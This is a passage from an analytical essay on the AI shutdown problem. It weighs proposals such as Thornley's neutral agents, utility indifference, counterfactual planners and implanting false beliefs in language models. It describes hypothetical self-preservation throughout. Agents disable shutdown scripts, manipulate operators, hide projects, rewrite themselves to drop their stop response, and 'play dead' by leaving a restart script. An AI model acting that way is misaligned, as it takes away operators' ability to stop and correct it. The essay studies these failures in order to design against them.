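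Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist shutdown would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips after surviving a feeble attempt, it will prefer a feeble attempt to a serious one. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a second step only from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent.

He adds that surviving without resisting would be good news too, because it would suggest that people were willing to let the agent work. He expects this evidence to matter more in most cases, because agents will probably be less certain about people than about their own power. He also expects both kinds of evidence to matter less as the agent learns more. People could make resistance less attractive by refusing to trade with agents that tried it.

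The argument about feeble attempts assumes that attempts using few resources are unlikely to succeed. This may not hold for software agents, since a single command can disable a shutdown script.

Thornley's definition of shutdown creates another gap. He defines it as receiving a specific signal, so that a neutral agent still has reason to avoid accidents. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of scoring 4 points or being hit by a car and scoring 0. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it scores 3. The run is the same length either way, so the robot compares an average of 2 for crossing now with 3 for waiting, and waits.

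But if operators cut the robot's power without sending the signal, that counts as an accident too, and the robot may use resources to prevent it. Similarly, an agent might hide a project from people who would sabotage it but leave the agent running. This should matter less if people who object to a project usually shut the agent down instead.

A neutral agent won't necessarily create neutral agents. Thornley answers that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would be neutral too. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then face the problem of getting it to do what the agent wanted. People could also watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance to shutdown.

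This is reassuring only if the agent has to make its helpers. An agent that can hire a model from another company doesn't need to copy itself or train anything, and the hired model may not be neutral. The original agent wouldn't pay extra for a model that resisted shutdown, but it might choose such a model for being cheaper or better at the job.

### The gains from running longer

Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or stay free, and that either way he would rather have kept his money. He concludes that he shouldn't pay, but ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can in a run of any given length, but ignores that it could make its run longer.

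In Thorstad's gridworld example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that extends the run and collects both coins. An agent trained with DReST extends only about half its runs. Both agents get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares the coins an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in the same number of steps.

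Suppose the short run offered 1 coin and the long run 1,000. The first agent would collect 1,000 coins each time, and the second would average 500.5. Adding coins to the long run increases this loss without limit but gives the second agent no reason to change. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem and regard the expected number of coins as closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness.

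Thornley had already replied to a similar objection based on a case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect her parked car. Whether she comes back to a smashed windshield or an intact one, she would rather not have paid. She should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

Thornley says the owner's argument for keeping her money fails because she would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. By contrast, the POST agent doesn't prefer a long run after resisting shutdown to a short run after allowing it, so allowing shutdown doesn't deprive it of anything it prefers.

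This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but not the complaint about performance. The agent's users may well prefer a long, productive run to a short one, even though the agent doesn't. One of Thornley's own examples shows how much they could lose. An agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will make another $100 for its user. The chance of that is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals, so working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3. But stealing makes $1 more whether or not the agent reaches the next step, so a neutral agent steals, and would do so even if the next step were worth $1 million.

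Thornley acknowledges that this recklessness is a downside, but points out that the agent still lets people shut it down and retrain it. If they train it to treat the theft as worth nothing, it works honestly. This is a good remedy when people object to the act itself. It is less suitable for, say, a lawful but noisy way of working, which does harm only by leading operators to end a valuable run. Developers would have to find each such case and decide how heavily to penalise it.

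The loss in Thorstad's example is unlimited partly because only the agent can extend the run. Operators normally decide how long an agent works. If they know that a longer run would collect 1,000 coins, they can leave the agent on, and it will collect as many as it can. They miss out on coins when they don't know how much the agent would gain from more time, or when its conduct leads them to stop it. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax, and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

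## Whether an agent would keep a planning model it knows to be false

All of these designs depend on the agent continuing to decide as its designers intended. But an agent that writes software may be able to study and change its own code, or build a successor that decides differently. Reflective stability is an agent's tendency to keep its way of deciding when it is able to make such changes. Even an agent that cannot rewrite itself might stop planning on an assumption because it has learned that the assumption is false.

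### What evidence does to a false belief

Suppose designers train an agent to believe there is one chance in a million that its shutdown button works. The agent watches people press the buttons on similar machines, which always stop if the buttons work and stop by chance one time in ten if they don't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each stop multiplies the odds of a working button by ten. After five stops the agent puts the probability at 9 per cent, and after six at 50 per cent. In the running example, the agent prefers Block to Leave once this probability passes about 17 per cent, so the sixth stop makes it disable its button. Starting at one in a trillion would only delay this until the twelfth stop.

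An agent that assigns a probability of exactly zero to the shutdown button working cannot be convinced otherwise, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Thornley remarks that such an agent would not change its mind even if it heard God's voice contradict it.

But the agent still has to explain what it sees. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that its operators are staging the demonstrations, in which case the machines are sure to stop. Otherwise, each stop is a coincidence with a probability of one in ten. Five such coincidences have a probability of one in 100,000, so after five stops the agent is 91 per cent sure that its operators are staging them. An agent that had started with even odds on a working button would put the chance of staging at about one in 5,000 after the same five stops. Ruling out the true explanation has made the first agent distrust its operators,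 which could affect how it responds to anything they tell it.

Evidence has no such effect when the assumption lies outside the agent's beliefs, so the agent can know that the button works and still leave it alone. An agent with utility indifference may raise its estimated chance of a button press from 1 to 30 per cent, but its compensating term cancels the effect on its plans. More data make a counterfactual planner's learned model more accurate but don't change the rest of the planning world, unless the working button reappears inside the learned model. A causally indifferent agent's weights are constants in a formula, and a Neutrality+ agent's scales are part of its preferences.

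### False beliefs in language models

Designers would have to train a language model to believe the false claim, because they can't write a probability into it directly. Recent experiments give some idea of how long such a belief would last. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Their most successful method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true.

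The fine-tuned models generally used their false beliefs in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning the wrong temperature for baking cakes. The researchers told each model that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly weakened the fine-tuned beliefs, but models given the false claim in a prompt often dropped it. Most fine-tuned beliefs also survived a four-turn debate with another model.

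Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less durable. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A false belief about shutdown might fall into either group. A model could probably keep believing that a particular button is disconnected, since nothing else it has learned rules this out. The belief that nobody can ever stop it conflicts with most of what it has learned about computers. The narrower belief should last longer, but it would protect only that button.

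Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its prompt. This would let designers change the false assumption without retraining the model. On simple questions about claims that were not in its training data, the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt 65 per cent of the time after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. But when a user said that authoritative sources contradicted the claim, the trained model abandoned it more often than models fine-tuned on a single claim did.

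Fine-tuning on a single claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed. This is a mild version of the effect Thornley worries about, in which one false belief distorts others.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may only be playing a role, or may hold the belief in some contexts and not in others. For shutdown, this could be worse than having no false belief, because a model that ignored its shutdown button in tests but used accurate knowledge in deployment would pass every check and then resist. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of this by measuring how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" registered inside the model as it answered. In the trained model, these words registered about as strongly for false claims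 in the tag as for true ones. This is encouraging, but their main results come from a small model with 8 billion parameters, and such experiments seldom use facts that a model could check by acting.

### An exception to everything else the agent knows

The proposal to stipulate what people try to do, instead of whether the button goes down, led to a debate about whether an agent would keep a planning model it knows to be false. Under this proposal, the AI would be trained in simulations where chance alone determines whether people want to stop it. It should then learn that its behaviour doesn't affect whether they want to.

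A commenter objected that a capable agent would not accept such an exception, because everything else it had observed would support ordinary cause and effect, including that frightening people changes what they want. It would conclude that something strange had been interfering with people's brains during training. Once deployed, it would notice that people reached for the button just after it did something alarming. It would then infer that it could influence them after all, and it would again have a reason to manipulate them.

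The author replied that neural networks learn whatever patterns their training contains, including exceptions to general rules. If every training run violates a rule in the same place, the network will learn that the rule doesn't hold there. He pointed out that most people also tolerate such exceptions. He conceded that an agent that kept running might eventually gather enough evidence to outweigh its training.

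That concession supports most of the commenter's objection, at least for an agent that has to learn the false assumption from examples. The better such an agent is at finding general explanations, the sooner it should find the real one. The objection doesn't apply to an agent whose designers have written the assumption into its objective. Such an agent may work out exactly how people respond to it and still not use that knowledge when it compares its options.

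### Which rewrites an agent would accept

An agent that can change its own code will judge a new version by the standard it has now. As Armstrong puts it, an AI with one utility function will switch to another if it expects the switch to serve the first one better. Whether such an agent would keep the false assumption therefore depends on how, under each design, it values a version of itself without that assumption.

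Suppose an agent with utility indifference is about to hand its job to a new version of itself. Calculating the compensating term uses computing power worth half a point. The agent can keep the term (Faithful). It can drop the term but keep the response to the button, and the result is an ordinary maximiser that blocks the button (Guarding). Or it can drop both, so that the new version keeps working after a press (Unstoppable). An agent that keeps working after a press scores −1,000 under the shutdown utility function.

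| New version | Value with no press | Shutdown score after a press | Present agent's valuation | True expected value at a 30% chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 99.5 | 0 | 99.5 | 69.65 |
| Guarding | 95 | −5 | 95 | 94 (1% chance of a press) |
| Unstoppable | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −230 |

The agent chooses Unstoppable to save half a point. This choice loses 1,000 points after a press, but the compensating term cancels that loss, as it does for any other choice that matters only after a press. If running each of the three versions used the same number of points, the agent would be indifferent between Faithful and Unstoppable. The agent never gains from the absence of the adjustment itself, but it won't give anything up to keep the adjustment.

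The agent rejects Guarding for the same reason that it rejects Block, so an accurate planner seems wasteful to it. This gives the agent a reason to keep its false assumption, but the assumption doesn't protect the shutdown button.

Armstrong's remarks on self-improvement fit this. He calls his adjustment a filter and notes that filtering a utility function a second time changes nothing. He thinks it "feels evident" that an AI with a filtered function will replace it only with another filtered one, unless it has some outside reason not to, such as another agent that has sworn to blow up any AI with a filtered function. But he warns that this is "not automatically true", and that the AI might undermine the filter in other ways. For instance, it might raise the value of turning against people in worlds where the random event that could set off the explosives never happens, since the filter doesn't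 affect those worlds. He suggests coding the filter in one central place where people can easily check it, so that the AI would find it hard to remove unnoticed.

His explosives also have an advantage over a shutdown button because they destroy the AI regardless of its code, so an AI that stays indifferent to them stays destructible. A button usually relies on the agent's own software to respond, and a rewrite of that software can remove the response without making the agent any less indifferent.

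A counterfactual planner assesses each version of itself in its planning world, where the button can't stop it. It would also reject a version with an accurate planning model, because that version would waste 5 points on blocking the button. But the stop rule has no effect in the planning world, so the planner would delete it if this saved any computing power. The planner would then still have the false model, but the button that the model was meant to protect would no longer work. Designers would have to put the stop rule on separate hardware or make it hard to change.

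The whisky experiment showed that a Q-learning agent is even less careful about changes to itself. It might accept almost any change to its behaviour for a small reward.

The design with fixed weights does better. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a causally indifferent agent values a faithful version of itself at 80.5, the value of Prepare minus the half point for computing. It values Guarding at 65 and Unstoppable at −230. It would therefore give up to 15.5 points to avoid becoming an accurate planner, and far more to keep its response to the button. A Neutrality+ agent with matching scales would make the same comparison. In both cases, designers must make sure the score after a press includes what successors do.

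### When a neutral agent disagrees with its later self

Thornley acknowledges in a note that Neutrality+ agents have another reason to rewrite themselves, because their preferences can reverse when they receive some news.

In a simplified version of his example, an agent is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will make $1 in a two-step run whatever it does. If it lands tails, the agent can allow shutdown or resist it.

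| Choice after tails | Chance of a one-step run | Money in a one-step run | Chance of a two-step run | Money in a two-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.8 | $1 | 0.2 | $6 |
| Resist | 0.2 | $1 | 0.8 | $5 |

Once the coin has landed tails, a neutral agent allows shutdown. Resisting makes no difference to the money in a one-step run and loses $1 in a two-step run.

Before the toss, the agent has to account for the possibility of heads. If it plans to allow shutdown after tails, most of its two-step runs will follow heads and make only $1, so two-step runs will average $1.83. If it plans to resist, more of its two-step runs will follow tails, and they will average $2.78. One-step runs make $1 either way. The agent therefore wants its later self to resist, even though it knows that self will prefer to allow shutdown. With equal scales, a Neutrality+ agent would pay as much as 47 cents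 at the first step to change its own preferences in advance.

These choices violate Independence, one of the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. Roughly, Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Thornley accepts that the threat of exploitation might lead neutral agents to modify themselves, but replies that his points about managing the news apply here too, and that modifying their preferences will probably be difficult and take a lot of resources.

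A causally indifferent agent with fixed weights doesn't have this conflict. It stipulates how long the run will last, so it doesn't treat a longer run as evidence about the coin. It prefers to allow shutdown after tails both before and after the toss. An agent is therefore less stable if its preferences depend on what is likely *given* a certain run length than if it treats the length as independent of everything else.

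### A money pump with three options

The oldest worry about incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit an agent that has them with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off.

Suppose an agent satisfies POST, so it has no preference between runs of different lengths. It holds a contract for a long run that makes $100 (Long). A trader offers to exchange it for a short run that makes $40 (Short). If the agent accepts, the trader offers to exchange Short for a long run that makes $99 (Long minus $1).

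The agent prefers Long to Long minus $1 but has no preference between Short and either of them. If it considers each offer separately and chooses at random, it keeps Long half the time, ends with Short a quarter of the time, and ends with Long minus $1 a quarter of the time. In the last case it has lost a dollar for nothing. The trader could repeat the offers and take another dollar whenever the agent accepted both, and no single exchange would go against the agent's preferences.

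An agent that was merely indifferent between Long and Short would not have this problem, because it would reliably prefer Short to Long minus $1 and refuse the final exchange.

### Committing to complete preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with preferential gaps has a reason to remove the gaps. They model such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change its topping only if both agree. The table shows how much each of them values three toppings.

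| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so together they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

Suppose that over 100 evenings John and David would have mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. On mushroom evenings they get a final offer of anchovy, which John always vetoes, and on anchovy evenings they get a final offer of pepperoni, which David always vetoes. They could instead sign a contract that randomly lifts John's veto a quarter of the time and David's a third of the time. On average, ten evenings would then change from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving 30 evenings of mushroom, 30 of anchovy and 40 of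 pepperoni. John's total would rise from 200 to 210 and David's from 190 to 200.

If the two still have vetoes they can profitably trade away, they have a reason to sign another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the contracting ends only when the pair behave like a single agent with a utility function. On this view, designers can't rely on preferential gaps to keep an agent neutral, because the agent will commit to closing them.

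The same kind of bargain can undermine a shutdown button. Suppose a POST agent has a 10 per cent chance of a good long run, a 40 per cent chance of a poor long run and a 50 per cent chance of a short run. It could resist shutdown in some cases where a longer run would be good, and cause shutdown in equally many cases where it would be poor. This might change the chances to 40, 10 and 50 per cent. A short run is as likely as before, but the long runs are better on average. The agent has managed the news by changing which runs are cut short, without ever preferring a long run to a short one.

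The argument works only for an agent that can easily make binding commitments. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that it also requires an odd mix of foresight and short-sightedness, since John and David consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they use their vetoes. They suggest that this could still describe a system whose preferences a designer or a training process has adjusted beforehand. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, they would value a topping partly for what they could later exchange it for, and the contract would have to allow for changes in that value. The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell present it as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

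### Plans that avoid the loss

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes the claim that preferential gaps lead an agent to choose badly. He distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences force it into from those they only permit. Trading Long for Short and then Short for Long minus $1 is only permitted, since the agent could have refused either offer. An agent avoids forced money pumps, even if it never looks ahead, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

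To avoid the permitted kind, the agent needs a rule for choosing between plans. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable and rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. An agent that has traded Long for Short would therefore refuse to trade Short for Long minus $1, because it could have kept Long. The trader gets nothing, and the agent still has no preference between long and short runs.

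Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never ends up with an option that is worse than another it could have planned for. When the agent makes a fresh plan at each step and faces uncertainty, the proof requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Operators may press the shutdown button because they foresee what the agent will do next, so shutdown often violates this condition. But another of his theorems doesn't need the condition for an agent that reasons backwards from the last choice it might face.

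Petersen considers the worry that such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but it still chose arbitrarily. Petersen argues that the same is true of the agent whenever it knows which choices may lie ahead. If it doesn't, some gaps in its preferences may in effect close when new options appear, but he proves a limit on this that depends on how many options the agent cannot compare with one another.

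These results answer the objection that incomplete preferences waste money, but they give less assurance that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone. A participant in the online discussion pointed out that an agent could adopt a plan at the outset that includes manipulating the button. In the example with good and poor long runs, the plan with chances of 40, 10 and 50 per cent is better than the plan with chances of 10, 40 and 50. An agent that chooses between whole plans would therefore pick the first, which includes manipulating the button, if it lost nothing by doing so.

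### Resolute choice

Thornley's answer to the money pump is that agents can be resolute. A resolute agent chooses a plan and keeps to it, even if a later step goes against what it would then prefer. It might plan to keep Long, or to take Short and stay with it, but it would never plan to end with Long minus $1. Philosophers disagree about whether following a plan this way is rational, but Thornley is more interested in what advanced artificial agents will do. An agent that can store a plan can presumably learn to follow it.

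Thornley grants that a resolute agent in the money pump acts as though it preferred Short to Long minus $1, so in effect it has lost one of its preferential gaps. He doesn't expect this to make the agent resist shutdown, because keeping to a plan can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. A neutral agent prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it whenever resisting leaves it with less in a run of any length. To undo that preference, the agent would first have to choose between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long, and Thornley thinks competent agents never face such a choice.

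A Neutrality+ agent has an even simpler defence against the trader. Its preferences between the lotteries it faces in its work are already complete, so the trader has no gap to exploit there, and completing the agent's remaining preferences would change little.

The bargain in which the agent manages the news is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on a gap. Thornley replies that manipulating the button uses resources. If an agent spends money on it at the start, its short runs become worse. The new plan is then no longer at least as good as the old one for every length, so Neutrality doesn't require the manipulation. But a Neutrality+ agent adds up gains and losses across lengths, so it would accept a small loss in its short runs for a larger gain in its long ones.

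The reply also depends on resistance making short runs worse. A critic in the discussion gave cases where it might not. An agent may have idle computing power, or it may be drafting a long-term plan that will be worth nothing if someone shuts it down tomorrow, so taking time from the plan to tamper with the button makes its short run no worse. Lying to operators might even take less effort than gathering true information for them. Operators could respond by penalizing tampering, as long as the penalty applies soon enough to affect even the shortest run.

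### Further training

Developers often continue to train an agent after it has learned to be neutral, and this can change its preferences whether or not it would have chosen to. In the gridworld example with 1 coin in a short run and 1,000 in a long one, always extending the run earns almost twice as much as choosing each length half the time, so training a neutral agent further with a reward that only counted coins would favour extending every run. The high scores for neutrality that Thorstad reports come from agents trained with DReST, so they are little evidence that neutrality would survive training with a different reward. Developers would have to include rewards for neutrality in later training, or test for it again afterwards.

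Agents also meet situations that differ from those in which people tested them. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study whether an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown in one environment will behave the same way in a similar one. Suppose that every policy within a certain margin of the optimum leads to shutdown in fewer than ten steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin leads to shutdown in fewer than eleven. For language models, they prove a bound on how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall when the inputs change slightly.

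These guarantees cover changes in the agent's surroundings but not in its goals. The guarantee for nearly optimal agents also fails if an agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can escape. An agent that can write software might do this by stopping when asked and leaving a script to restart it. Even a tiny change to the environment can make such a state available, so an agent that reliably shut down in testing might never properly shut down once deployed.
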